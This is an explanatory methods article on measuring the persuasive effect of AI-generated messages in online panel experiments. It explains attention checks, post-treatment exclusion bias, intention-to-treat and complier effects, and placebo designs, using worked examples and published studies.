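# Measuring the persuasive effect of AI messages in online panels: attention checks, bot filters, exposure and null results

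## How these experiments work and where participants are lost

In a persuasion experiment in an online panel, researchers show a message to a randomly chosen group of survey participants and compare what they then say or do with the responses of other groups. An online panel is a pool of people who take surveys for pay through a platform such as Prolific or CloudResearch Connect. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide from the governance research network EGAP, explains that because chance decides who sees which version of the survey, differences between the groups' answers reflect the version they saw, plus some random noise. In experiments on AI persuasion, a language model writes the message or holds a conversation with the participant.

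AI developers want these measurements for model cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe the models' abilities and risks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and regulators need some measure of influence to apply that test. Governments also run their own experiments. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited British adults to see whether a chatbot could get them to sign real petitions. Social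 scientists want to answer an older question, whether the things that change people's opinions also change their conduct.

### One experiment from recruitment to analysis

Suppose a research team wants to know whether an appeal written by a language model makes people more likely to sign a petition for a new national park. The team advertises a ten-minute survey on a panel, and 2,000 members open it. The numbers in this example are invented.

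The survey starts by asking for age and country of residence, running a bot filter meant to stop software that completes surveys in place of people, and giving an attention check, a question with a known correct answer that catches people who are not reading. This screening removes 50 ineligible people, 30 entries that fail the bot filter and 120 people who fail the attention check, leaving 1,800 participants.

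In the next step, assignment, the software randomly places 900 people in the group that will see the appeal and 900 in a control group that will see a neutral text of the same length about the history of the postal service. At this point the groups differ only by chance, even in traits nobody has measured, such as how fond people are of hiking or how fast they read.

The appeal then appears on the screens of 900 people; 750 of them read it and 150 scroll past. The 150 are easy to overlook because they stay in the survey and answer the later questions like everyone else. They lack exposure, which means actually seeing, reading or engaging with the assigned message. *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024), a guide to weak results in survey experiments, explains that the more people ignore a message, the more the message group's experience resembles the control group's, and the closer the difference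 between the groups moves to zero.

Before the petition page loads, 45 members of the appeal group (5%) and 27 members of the control group (3%) close the browser. Researchers call this attrition, and because the rates differ between the groups, it is differential attrition. How much harm it does depends on the outcome being measured. The team knows that none of these 72 people signed the petition in the survey, so it can record them as non-signers. If the outcome were an opinion about national parks, the team would have no data for them.

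Of those who remain, 180 people in the appeal group and 135 in the control group sign. The survey then asks everyone what the text was about. This is a manipulation check, a question after the message that tests whether people noticed it or whether it changed what it was meant to change. Kane distinguishes factual checks, which have a right answer ("Which topic did the text discuss?"), from classic manipulation checks, which measure the belief or feeling the message was meant to shift, such as how threatened the participant thinks the countryside is. The team uses a factual check, and 95 people in the appeal group and 63 in the control group get it wrong.

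Finally, an analyst cleaning the file deletes 40 people who finished the survey implausibly fast, 20 from each group. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for randomised trials in medicine, distinguishes such exclusions from loss to follow-up, because loss to follow-up is often unavoidable whereas an exclusion is the investigator's choice. The trial report should therefore give the reason for any exclusion.

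If the team drops everyone who left, failed the final question or finished too fast, its file shrinks as follows.

| Stage | AI appeal | Neutral text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the survey | – | – | 2,000 |
| Screened out | – | – | 200 |
| Assigned | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Left before the petition page | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| Failed the question about the text | 95 | 63 | 158 |
| Deleted for finishing too fast | 20 | 20 | 40 |
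| Remaining | 740 | 790 | 1,530 |

The table has no separate row for the 150 people who ignored the appeal. Some of them are among the 95 who failed the final question, but others guessed the topic from the headline and passed.

### Why assignment is the dividing line

The 200 people screened out at the start were never in either group, so losing them cannot make the groups differ. But the result then describes only adult panel members who read survey questions with some care, so it is less useful to a campaign that wants to reach everybody else. The CONSORT commentary makes the same distinction in its list of the counts that a trial should report. The number of people turned away at enrolment bears only on external validity, which is how far a finding carries over to other people. The counts of who received the intervention and who completed it bear on internal validity, which is whether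 the comparison inside the study is sound.

After assignment, the message can affect who drops out or is excluded. An emotional appeal might irritate opponents of the park into closing the browser, while holding supporters' attention well enough for them to pass the final question. The 740 people left in the appeal group would then be friendlier to the park than the 790 left in the control group, even if the appeal changed nobody's willingness to sign. Bias is still possible when both groups lose the same number of people, because the 20 fast finishers in one group may differ from the 20 in the other. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that the resulting bias can run in either direction, and they advise researchers to put every attention check before the randomisation. They include checks unrelated to the message's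 topic, because a message can change how engaged people are, or what they are thinking about, when they reach the check.

Excluding participants can bias the comparison if the exclusion relies on information recorded after assignment. Analysts who exclude people after the study for failing a question they answered before assignment do not bias the comparison, because the message cannot have affected that answer. Excluding people for their reading time on the appeal is risky even if the team wrote the rule down in advance, because the appeal can affect how long people spend reading it.

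### The effect and its uncertainty

Each of the 1,800 participants has two possible outcomes, one if they read the appeal and one if they do not. The average treatment effect is the average difference between the two. If 21% would sign if all of them read the appeal and 15% would sign if none of them did, the average treatment effect is 6 percentage points. No team can observe this effect directly, because each participant either reads the appeal or does not, so the team compares groups.

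The intention-to-treat effect, or ITT, is the difference in outcome between everyone assigned to the message and everyone assigned to control. Here it is 180 out of 900 minus 135 out of 900, or 20% minus 15%, which is 5 points. According to the CONSORT commentary, an intention-to-treat analysis includes all randomised participants and keeps them in the group they were randomly assigned to. The 150 people who scrolled past therefore count in the appeal group, as do the 45 who left. This is why the ITT is smaller than the average treatment effect, which, Kane notes, implicitly assumes that everybody takes the treatment they are given. Only 750 of the 900, or five-sixths, read the appeal. If the people who ignored it would have responded like the rest, the average treatment effect is 6 points, and five-sixths of that is 5 points. The ITT suits the question of what happens when an organisation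 sends out an appeal that some recipients will ignore.

Another 1,800 people from the same panel would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error describes the typical size of that variation from one repetition of the study to the next. For a difference between two proportions it follows from the proportions and the group sizes:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 900 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 900) ≈ 0.018

That is 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 1.5 to 8.5 points. Over very many studies, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect, if all the assumptions behind the calculation were correct. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between 1.5 and 8.5 points, a misreading that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) include in a list of 25 common errors in *Statistical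 tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. One of the assumptions they name is that losses are random. If the exclusions had made the groups different, the width of a confidence interval for the 1,530 people who remain after every exclusion would not show it.

Statistical power is the probability, calculated when planning a study, that the test will reject the hypothesis of no effect if the true effect has a particular size. With 900 people in each group, a signing rate of 15% in the control group and a true ITT of 5 points, power is about 80%, so about one in five such studies would miss the effect. People who ignore the message also reduce power, because they shrink the effect that the study has to detect.

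### Opinions, intentions and actions

The invented team counted signatures. Many researchers instead ask about attitudes, meaning how favourably people judge something, or intentions, meaning what they expect to do. These answers don't commit participants to anything. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured both attitudes and intentions on health topics such as raw milk in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. Participants showed their attitude by rating drinking raw milk on scales from bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise. They showed their intention by stating how likely they were to drink it in the future.

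An action has consequences outside the questionnaire, but studies differ a good deal in how much participants must do for it to count. Hackenburg and colleagues first asked participants whether they wished to sign a petition. Those who did could go on to a separate website, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and press the button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed. Akbulut and colleagues, in their work on public policy, asked participants whether they were interested in signing a petition anonymously, and classed a yes as an "in-principle" commitment. In a separate task, participants could donate some or all of a guaranteed bonus, $3 in the American version, to a non-profit organisation. The organisation did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards and believed the money was at stake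 when they decided.

Both studies thus have an outcome called petition signing, but the two outcomes are quite different. The Google DeepMind study always offered participants a petition that matched the opinion they stated after the conversation. They could therefore sign a petition for the side the model argued for only if they had stated an opinion on that side. The model might already have changed that opinion, so the measure captures both opinion and willingness to act.

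### What counts as exposure

When the treatment is a single written message, participants more or less either read it or don't. The time they spend on the page, or their answer to a factual question afterwards, gives a rough indication of which.

In a chatbot conversation, the model responds to what each participant writes, so people in the same condition receive different messages and different amounts of exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed between two and ten turns, while Akbulut and colleagues required at least five. Participants who have to keep typing cannot scroll past the conversation, although they can still give one-word replies. A minimum number of turns can also convert inattention into attrition, because someone who would have ignored a written appeal and stayed in the data may instead abandon the survey.

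The control condition also matters more here. In the British study, the control group talked to an AI model too, but about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics, so the task required similar effort from both groups. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards to flip over, and the cards favoured one side. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading material, rather than the effect of hearing the argument at all. Chatting for five turns is also more work than flipping cards, which is another reason people might leave the two groups at different rates.

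AI text is easiest to miss when it is embedded in a page. Xu and colleagues built mock search pages with twelve results and a 100-word AI summary at the top, in the middle or not included at all, then told participants to browse. Participants could overlook the summary, or notice it and skip it. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the page had contained an AI summary and, if they said yes, whether they had read or skipped it. The answers help describe what happened on the page, but they are a poor basis for deciding whom to analyse because participants gave them after assignment. Xu and colleagues considered a separate manipulation check on participants unnecessary because they had verified the wording and position of every summary in advance. That verification establishes what was on the screen, but not how many people read it. The ITT from such an experiment is the effect of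 placing a summary on a page, and that placement is what a search company controls.

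## The causal argument against dropping participants after assignment

People who ignore a message dilute its measured effect, so a team that wants to know how the message affects its readers may want to drop everyone who seems not to have read it. The argument against doing this after assignment rests on potential outcomes, the two responses each participant could give, one under each condition. Random assignment determines which response the team observes, so each group shows, on average, how the other group would have responded under the same condition.

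When researchers drop participants because of something that happened after assignment, random assignment alone no longer determines who is in each group. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, writes that this "de-randomizes" an experiment, because the people who remain in the two groups no longer have the same potential outcomes on average. Statisticians call it conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning anything measured after assignment that assignment could have affected. Researchers also do it when they analyse only a subgroup defined by such a variable or control for the variable in a regression.

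### A false effect from a message that does nothing

Suppose the appeal for the national park changes nobody's behaviour. Each arm of the experiment has 1,000 people, of whom 300 are careless and 700 are careful. If 5% of the careless people and 20% of the careful people sign the petition, each arm produces 15 + 140 = 155 signatures. The signing rate is 15.5% in both arms, so the difference is zero, which is correct.

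The team now drops careless participants from the appeal arm alone, perhaps because its check is a question about the appeal, which the control group never saw. The signing rate is then 20% in the appeal arm and still 15.5% in the control arm, so a message with no effect appears to have raised signing by 4.5 percentage points. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around this wrong estimate without correcting it.

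Giving both arms the same check removes the false effect only if the same kind of people fail it in each arm, so that the careful are compared with the careful. Suppose the appeal opens with a photograph of a bear cub, and 100 of the careless people look at it long enough to pass. They still sign at a rate of 5%. The appeal arm now keeps 800 people and 145 signatures, a rate of 18.1%, and the appeal appears to discourage signing. Suppose instead that the appeal has no photograph and its text is dull, so 200 careful people with no interest in the outdoors skim it and fail. Only 12 of them sign. The remaining 500 people provide 128 signatures, a rate of 25.6%, and the appeal appears to encourage signing.

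| Who is dropped | Appeal arm | Control arm | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 155 of 1,000 (15.5%) | 155 of 1,000 (15.5%) | 0 |
| The careless, from the appeal arm only | 140 of 700 (20%) | 155 of 1,000 (15.5%) | +4.5 points |
| The careless, from both arms | 140 of 700 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 0 |
| All who fail, when the appeal helps 100 careless people pass | 145 of 800 (18.1%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | −1.9 points |
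| All who fail, when the appeal makes 200 careful people fail | 128 of 500 (25.6%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | +5.6 points |

Montgomery and colleagues derive a formula for the error. In a simplified form it is:

apparent effect = true effect + κ × (average of u in the message arm − average of u in the control arm)

Here u is a trait that influences the outcome, and κ is how much the outcome changes with one unit of that trait. The averages cover only the people the team keeps. In the example, u is 1 for careful people and 0 for careless ones, and κ is 15 points, the gap between their signing rates. Dropping careless people from one arm gives averages of 1 and 0.7, so the formula gives 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 points. With the bear cub, the averages are 0.875 and 1, so it gives 15 × −0.125, or about −1.9 points.

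With the dull appeal, the team keeps only careful participants, so the arms match perfectly on the trait the check was meant to measure. But they still differ in their interest in the outdoors, and this difference is harder to detect because the team may never have asked about it.

### Equal failure rates are not enough

Coppock sorts the subjects of an experiment into four types by whether they would respond under each condition, and we can sort participants the same way by whether they would pass a check. Some would pass after either text, some after neither, some only after the appeal, and some only after the neutral text. If the team drops everyone who fails, both arms keep the people who always pass, but the appeal arm also keeps those who pass only after the appeal, and the control arm also keeps those who pass only after the neutral text. The team cannot identify the people who always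 pass, because each participant takes the check under only one condition.

Dropping participants who fail a check can bias the estimate even when the same share fails in each arm, though researchers sometimes cite equal failure rates to defend an exclusion. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) give a counterexample in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, which can be adapted to petitions. Suppose one third of participants sign whatever they read, and pass the check only after the appeal. Another third never sign, and pass only after the neutral text. The remaining third never sign and always pass. Two-thirds of each arm pass, but half the people left in the appeal arm sign and nobody left in the control arm does. The exclusion therefore creates an apparent effect of 50 points, although the appeal changed no one's mind.

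Aronow and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale in data from a real survey. They repeated an experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino in which Americans read about a possible strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory. All versions put the effectiveness of nuclear weapons at 90%, but they put that of conventional weapons at 90%, 70% or 45%. Participants then had to say how the two compared. Similar shares failed this check in the 90% version (6.4%) and the 45% version (7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% version and 63.7% in the 45% version. Each of these groups probably had only a few dozen people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the groups also differed in party, region, religion and race.

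The original researchers dropped everyone who failed the check. Aronow and colleagues kept them in an analysis of 2,730 participants and found that the exclusion had weakened the study's main finding, that Americans become more willing to use nuclear weapons when these work better than the alternative. With everyone included, approval in the 70% version was practically indistinguishable from approval in the 45% version. The people who had been dropped had mistaken a moderate disadvantage of conventional weapons for a large one. The text caused that misreading, so dropping them removes part of the text's effect.

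Answers to a manipulation check can also reflect opinions that people held before the study. Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, had participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then asked which one it had depicted. The answers partly reflected what people already believed about the economy, and the correct answer differed between the arms, so the check tended to keep pessimists in the decline group and optimists in the prosperity group. Dropping participants who failed mixed the effect of the story with that of their earlier beliefs, and confirmed a hypothesis that Varaine considers likely false. An AI persuasion study that asks "Which side did the text argue for?" runs the same risk if people on each side tend to answer with their own view.

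### How common the practice is

Montgomery and colleagues read all 75 articles with experiments that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, or 46.7%, the researchers conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. In 16 articles they controlled for such a variable, in 11 they dropped or selected cases based on one, and in eight they did both. In nine articles, the researchers' own analysis showed that the treatment had changed a variable they conditioned on.

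The 46.7% is the share of studies at risk of bias, and some of them were probably barely biased. It includes one experiment that dropped seven of its 248 participants for not following instructions, which Montgomery and colleagues themselves think is unlikely to have mattered much. It also includes studies with involuntary attrition, which make up six of the 19 that lost cases.

Researchers in other fields also drop participants after assignment. Aronow and colleagues confirmed that 59 articles and 36 dissertations across the social sciences dropped people after a manipulation check or another post-treatment check, but they searched for examples, so these counts don't show how common the practice is. Coppock reviewed audit experiments, in which researchers send requests that differ only in, say, the sender's apparent ethnicity and record who gets an answer. Seven of 20 such studies of legislators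 and nine of 29 on employment wrongly restricted some analysis to those who responded. Coppock also found this mistake in a study of charitable giving that compared gift sizes among donors only. Researchers who measure AI persuasion with donations could easily make it too.

### What exclusions did to real estimates

Montgomery and colleagues tested how far excluding participants can move a result by simulating experiments with 2,000 participants and a treatment that had no effect on the outcome. In each simulation, they deleted the 15% of participants with the highest values of a variable that depended on both the treatment and an unmeasured trait. They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The full samples gave estimates centred on zero. After the deletions, the estimates were too high or too low, depending on how strongly the treatment affected the variable and how the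 unmeasured trait affected the outcome.

The reanalyses of real experiments are more informative than simulations, because the designers of a simulation choose its numbers. Broockman and Butler had state legislators send letters to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue, and later asked the constituents whether they approved of the legislator and whether they remembered a letter. Broockman and Butler kept everyone in the analysis and found that the letter raised approval by 13.5 points. Montgomery and colleagues then dropped people who did not remember a letter, to see how the estimate would change.

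| Who is dropped | Estimated effect on approval | Standard error | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.5 points | 5.8 | 193 |
| Those in the letter group who recalled no letter | 23.2 points | 7.1 | 146 |
| Those in both groups who recalled no letter | 9.7 points | 11.8 | 66 |

The estimate rose to 23.2 because the constituents who remembered the letter already had a better opinion of their legislator, and dropping the others raised the letter group's average. The fall to 9.7 is harder to explain. Only 17% of the control group reported a letter, compared with 55% of the letter group, and the exclusion removed two-thirds of the sample, so the drop could be bias or noise. Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between such estimates need not be statistically significant, but they point out that a researcher would have drawn a different conclusion from each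 row.

In their own experiment, they reversed the sign of an effect. They showed 1,234 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a biography of Allison Eid, then a judge on Colorado's supreme court, and told half of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But it appeared to raise support by 0.26 among participants who placed Eid close to themselves politically, and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest.

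Both subgroup results were highly significant, but neither came from comparing similar people. The endorsement made Eid look about one point more conservative on a seven-point scale, so the people who felt close to her were mostly moderates in the control group and more conservative in the endorsement group. Asking participants about their own ideology before they saw the biography did not prevent this, because they judged Eid's ideology after seeing it.

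A single exclusion can move two estimates from the same study in opposite directions. Dickson, Gordon and Huber ran a laboratory game in which an authority could penalise players who did not pay into a common pot, and the other players could help or hinder it. They dropped rounds in which the authority had targeted someone who did pay. Montgomery and colleagues found that, when those rounds were dropped, the estimated effect of letting the authority keep the penalties shrank in size from −1.06 to −0.66 where players could see everyone's contributions, and grew from −0.37 to −0.79 where they could not.

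### When exclusion is harmless

Dropping people does not bias the comparison if nobody's result on the check depends on which arm they are in. A check before assignment always meets this condition, and a variable measured later can meet it too. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, reserve the term "post-treatment" for variables that the treatment may influence, regardless of when they are measured. For example, a team can ask for year of birth on the last page and remove everyone under 18 without causing bias, as long as the message does not make people lie about their age or leave before that page. But even variables that seem stable may not meet the condition. Montgomery and colleagues cite evidence that some treatments can change the racial or partisan identity people report.

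In the formula, the bias also disappears if the people who fail would have behaved just like those who pass, because κ is then zero. Dropping them would only reduce precision. But a team has little reason to assume this, since it added the check expecting careless people to answer differently.

Data can show that an exclusion is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If failure rates differ between the arms by more than chance would explain, the message affects who passes. The same is true if the participants who remain in each arm differ in age or party by more than chance would explain. Finding no such difference proves little, as the counterexample and the dull appeal show.

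Asking questions before the message can also bias results, by priming people to react differently to it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, weigh this against the bias from asking afterwards, for questions that divide participants into subgroups, such as how secure they feel about their land. They conclude that with either order, researchers can learn little about how an effect differs between subgroups unless they add assumptions.

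Even when excluding participants does no visible harm, some of those who remain may be inattentive. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalyse an experiment in which 376 people read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. Stressing public safety instead of free speech lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 points among all participants, by 41.1 points among those who had passed a check before reading, and by 39.7 points among those who passed all four checks, three of which came after the article. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the later checks did no visible harm here. But some inattentive people pass checks by luck, and some attentive people fail them by mistake. By combining three checks, Nakamura and Imai estimate an effect of 47.9 points among the truly attentive. This estimate assumes that mistakes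 on different checks are unrelated among people of the same attentiveness, age and gender, and that inattentive people do not respond to the article on average.

### Predicting the direction and size of the bias

Researchers can sometimes work out which way an exclusion will bias their estimate. The bear cub made people more likely to pass, and careful people were already more likely both to pass and to sign. The appeal arm therefore ended up with a smaller share of careful people and too few signatures, which made the bias negative. Montgomery and colleagues work through the same pattern in an appendix, using a normally distributed trait. Reversing any one of the three relationships reverses the sign of the bias. In studies like Varaine's, the bias favours the hypothesis if beliefs participants already held push the outcome in the same direction as the beliefs the story is supposed to create.

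This reasoning holds only if the message moves everyone's chance of passing in the same direction and one trait dominates. Blackwell and colleagues formalise similar assumptions for their subgroup comparisons and show that they narrow the range of possible answers and sometimes determine the sign. A political message from a chatbot may well violate these assumptions. It could hold the attention of supporters, lead opponents to skim and confuse people who know little about the issue, and each group would bias the estimate differently. If the team hasn't measured the trait behind these reactions, it cannot estimate κ, or even its sign.

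The size of the bias is even harder to determine. Montgomery and colleagues write that it can be of any size, which is true in general but too pessimistic for a yes-or-no outcome with few exclusions. If the team in the example drops 20 of the 1,000 people in each arm, the worst case is that all 20 are signers in one arm and non-signers in the other, which produces a false effect of about 2 points. If it drops 300 from each arm, the worst case is 22 points. Even the smaller exclusion can matter, because a persuasion study may be designed to detect an effect of only 2 points.

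Such worst cases are a form of bounds, the lowest and highest effects that the data allow. Researchers can also calculate bounds for the people who would pass in either arm, but the range is often too wide to be useful. In the nuclear weapons study, the bounds for the three versions overlapped. Coppock calculated bounds for an experiment in which election officials answered fewer emails from senders with Latino names. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies were less friendly. For officials who would have replied to either name, the effect on friendliness was between −66 and +65 points. Counting no reply as "not friendly" kept every official in the analysis and gave a clear answer to a slightly different question. Latino names reduced the chance of getting a friendly reply by 6 points.

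Reporting results with and without the exclusions is useful, but the difference between them does not measure the bias from excluding people. Suppose a chatbot trial finds an effect of 3 points among all participants and 5 points among the 60% in each arm who pass a check at the end. The true effect could be 5 points on those who pass and zero on those who fail, in which case the exclusion only removed dilution. It could also be 3 points on everyone, with selection bias adding 2 points among those who pass. A team can keep every participant and still learn about those who read the message by estimating the complier average causal effect, which is the average effect on people who are exposed to the message if assigned to it and not otherwise. This estimate also relies on assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee.

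## Estimating the effect on people who saw the message

The ITT averages in people who never read the message, so a team that wants to know whether an AI-written appeal persuades its readers can fairly object to it. Harden, Sokhey and Runge (2019), in *Accounting for Noncompliance in Survey Experiments*, argue that researchers usually want to know the effect of taking in a text rather than the effect of being shown it, yet often report the ITT as though it measured the effect of taking it in. *Inference of Sample Complier Average Causal Effects in Completely Randomized Experiments* (2023) summarises the usual defence of the ITT, which is that nobody can force people to take a treatment, so the effect of assigning it may matter most for policy.

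This defence is weaker for a panel experiment than for a field trial, because researchers pay panel members to look at the page. The share of panel members who read an appeal is a poor guide to the share of people who would open it in their inbox. A campaign that expects one recipient in ten to read its appeal would learn more from the effect on readers. It could multiply that effect by its own exposure rate to estimate the average effect across all recipients, as long as its readers respond like the panel's.

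### Four responses to the same data

A team can report the ITT anyway, keep only the participants who saw the message, estimate the CACE, or give the control group a placebo. The placebo is a text or conversation on an unrelated topic, which people can read or ignore just as they can the message.

In an invented trial of the national park appeal, each arm has 2,000 people. In the appeal arm, 1,500 people read the text and 500 ignore it. Because assignment is random, the control arm also contains about 1,500 people who would have read the appeal, though the team cannot tell who they are. Of these would-be readers, 20% sign the petition without the appeal and 24% sign after reading it. Of the people who would ignore the appeal, 8% sign in either arm.

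| Response | Appeal side | Comparison side | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITT: compare everyone assigned | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 340 of 2,000 (17%) | 3 points |
| Compare readers with the whole control arm | 360 of 1,500 (24%) | 340 of 2,000 (17%) | 7 points |
| Compare readers with everyone who did not read the appeal | 360 of 1,500 (24%) | 380 of 2,500 (15.2%) | 8.8 points |
| CACE: divide the ITT by the share exposed | – | – | 4 points |
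| Compare readers of the appeal with readers of a placebo text | 360 of 1,500 (24%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 4 points |

The true effect on readers is 4 points. The two estimates that compare readers with wider groups are too high, at 7 and 8.8 points, because of selection bias. Readers sign more readily than people who ignore appeals.

With real data, selection bias can reverse a result. In an earlier experiment by Harden, 1,975 American adults read a state legislator's reply to a constituent about run-down school buildings. In one version, the legislator had obtained money for the district by amending an unrelated transport bill. In the other, the legislature had divided money from an education bill according to need. The transport-bill version lowered the legislator's rating by about 3 points out of 100 among everyone assigned to it. But when Harden and colleagues compared people who had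 spent long enough on that version to have read it with everyone else, it appeared to raise the rating by 3 to 4 points. Presumably, people who took their time gave the legislator higher ratings whichever version they saw.

### Dividing by the share exposed

The ITT is a weighted average of two effects, one on people who read the appeal when assigned to it and one on people who do not:

ITT = share exposed × effect on the exposed + share unexposed × effect on the unexposed

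If the appeal has no effect on people who do not read it, the last term is zero. Dividing both sides by the share exposed then gives the CACE:

CACE = ITT / share exposed = 3 points / 0.75 = 4 points

The team does not need to identify who in the control arm would have read the message, because random assignment gives both arms the same proportion of such people, apart from chance differences.

The formula assumes that assignment was random, that the message has no effect without exposure, and that nobody who would otherwise have seen the message avoids it because they were assigned to it. Such avoidance cannot occur in most panel experiments, because the control group has no access to the message, but it can when the treatment is a chatbot that anyone can open in another tab. A curious participant might try the chatbot unprompted but refuse when told to use it. When some control participants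 are also exposed, Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, divides by the difference in exposure between the groups. If 75% of the message group and 5% of the control group use the chatbot, the divisor is 0.70.

The assumption that the message has no effect without exposure is easier to violate. Some of the 500 people who ignored the appeal will have seen its headline. If the headline alone raised the signing rate among the 500 by 2 points, the ITT would be 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 points. Dividing by 0.75 would then give an effect on readers of about 4.7 points instead of 4, because the ITT includes the headline's effect on people the team counted as unexposed.

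Even when the assumptions hold, the CACE doesn't reveal how the other 500 would respond if someone persuaded them to read the appeal.

Rescaling also adds no power. In the example, dividing the ITT by 0.75 also raises its standard error from 1.2 points to 1.6, and the 95% confidence interval goes from 0.6–5.4 points to 0.8–7.2 points. Both estimates are 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the evidence that the appeal works is as strong as before. (This calculation leaves out the small uncertainty from estimating the share exposed.) A team that finds no significant ITT therefore can't make the result significant by switching to the CACE.

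### Rescaled results from published experiments

Harden and colleagues reviewed 130 articles with survey experiments that five political science journals published from 2006 to 2016. Only 17 mentioned that participants might not have taken in the treatment. To see how much this matters, they looked for articles with public data that reported a reading time or a manipulation check. They managed to replicate five, and added Harden's experiment with the legislator. The six experiments yielded 51 estimates.

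Moving from the ITT to the CACE increased the size of the estimated effects by a median of 28%. The middle half of the increases ranged from 5% to 71%, and one exceeded 200%. Under the simple formula, an increase of 28% corresponds to an exposure rate of 78%. The standard errors grew by a median of 59%, so the estimates typically became less certain. Harden and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept because most of the original researchers had not designed their checks to measure exposure.

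In the legislator experiment, the CACE depends heavily on how exposure is defined. The replies were about 157 words long, and half the participants left the page within 31 seconds. If everyone who stayed for at least 15 seconds counts as a reader, 74% of participants are readers and the CACE is 35% larger than the ITT. With a 45-second cutoff, only 28% are readers and the CACE is 260% larger than the ITT, about 10 points compared with 3.

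The participants and their ratings are the same, and nearly all of this change comes from the division. Dividing by 0.74 adds 35%, and dividing by 0.28 adds 257%. The 10-point estimate is valid only if the text had no effect on anyone who spent less than 45 seconds on it, but someone reading at a normal speed of 250 words a minute finishes in about 38 seconds. Harden and colleagues consider 35 or 45 seconds the most reasonable cutoffs. A long cutoff may help identify people who surely read the text, but the share of people who pass it is a poor divisor, because the cutoff counts many faster readers as unexposed.

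They recommend testing the measure in a pilot study and committing to it before collecting the main data, so nobody can choose the cutoff that gives the largest effect. They also suggest combining reading time with questions about the text, so that a fast reader who answers correctly would still count as having seen the message.

### Giving the control group a placebo

Dividing by the share exposed keeps people who ignored the message in the calculation, where they add noise but no information about its effect. A placebo lets a team remove them from both arms. Nickerson describes a campaign to increase voting in Denver's 2002 primaries that used this method. Households in small neighbourhoods were randomly divided into three groups. Canvassers left one group alone, encouraged another to vote and encouraged the third, the placebo group, to recycle. Because of rain and a shortage of volunteers,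 the canvassers never attempted most neighbourhoods. Where they did knock, they reached about one person in six.

The recycling message was the placebo. It identified people who answer the door, so that researchers could compare their turnout with that of people who answered and heard about voting. Nickerson analysed the same campaign in three ways.

| Comparison | People analysed | Share of message group reached | Estimated effect on people reached | Standard error |
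|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting group and untouched group, all neighbourhoods | 11,080 | 5.1% | 17.7 points | 18.2 |
| Voting group and untouched group, attempted neighbourhoods | 3,398 | 16.7% | 13.2 points | 10.0 |
| People reached about voting and people reached about recycling | 562 | 100% | 8.6 points | 4.1 |

The placebo comparison has the smallest sample but by far the smallest standard error. When the two arms are equal in size and outcomes vary about as much among the people exposed as among everyone else, using a placebo multiplies the standard error of the CACE by the square root of the share exposed. Here that share is 0.167 and its square root is 0.41, so the standard error falls from 10.0 points to the 4.1 in the table.

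Placebos help most when few people see the message. The gain is much smaller in the petition example, where 75% of people read the appeal and the standard error falls only from 1.6 to 1.5 points.

Placebos also cost money in the field, because canvassers have to knock on the placebo group's doors too. For a fixed number of successful contacts, Nickerson shows that a placebo improves precision only if the share of people reached is smaller than the share assigned to the message, which means below 50% when the two groups are the same size. This rule doesn't apply to online panels, because they have to pay control participants anyway and showing them an unrelated text costs almost nothing extra. In a panel, a placebo can therefore improve precision at any exposure rate below 100%.

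A suitable placebo can be hard to find. It must not affect the outcome, it must reach the same kind of people as the message, and the same kind of people must drop out of both groups. These requirements can conflict. Nickerson imagines testing a political documentary against the romantic comedy *Shakespeare in Love*. The comedy is unlikely to change anyone's politics, but the people who sit through it will differ from those who sit through the documentary. Another political documentary would keep a more similar audience but might also change their attitudes.

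Canvassing largely avoids this conflict because people open the door before they know what the visitor wants. Readers of a text, however, already know its subject when they decide whether to continue. Hikers who would finish the national park appeal may quit a history of the postal service, so the people who finish each text may not be comparable. A chatbot study could come closer to the canvassing design by asking participants to press a button to start the conversation before they learn its topic. The people who press it would then be comparable across arms.

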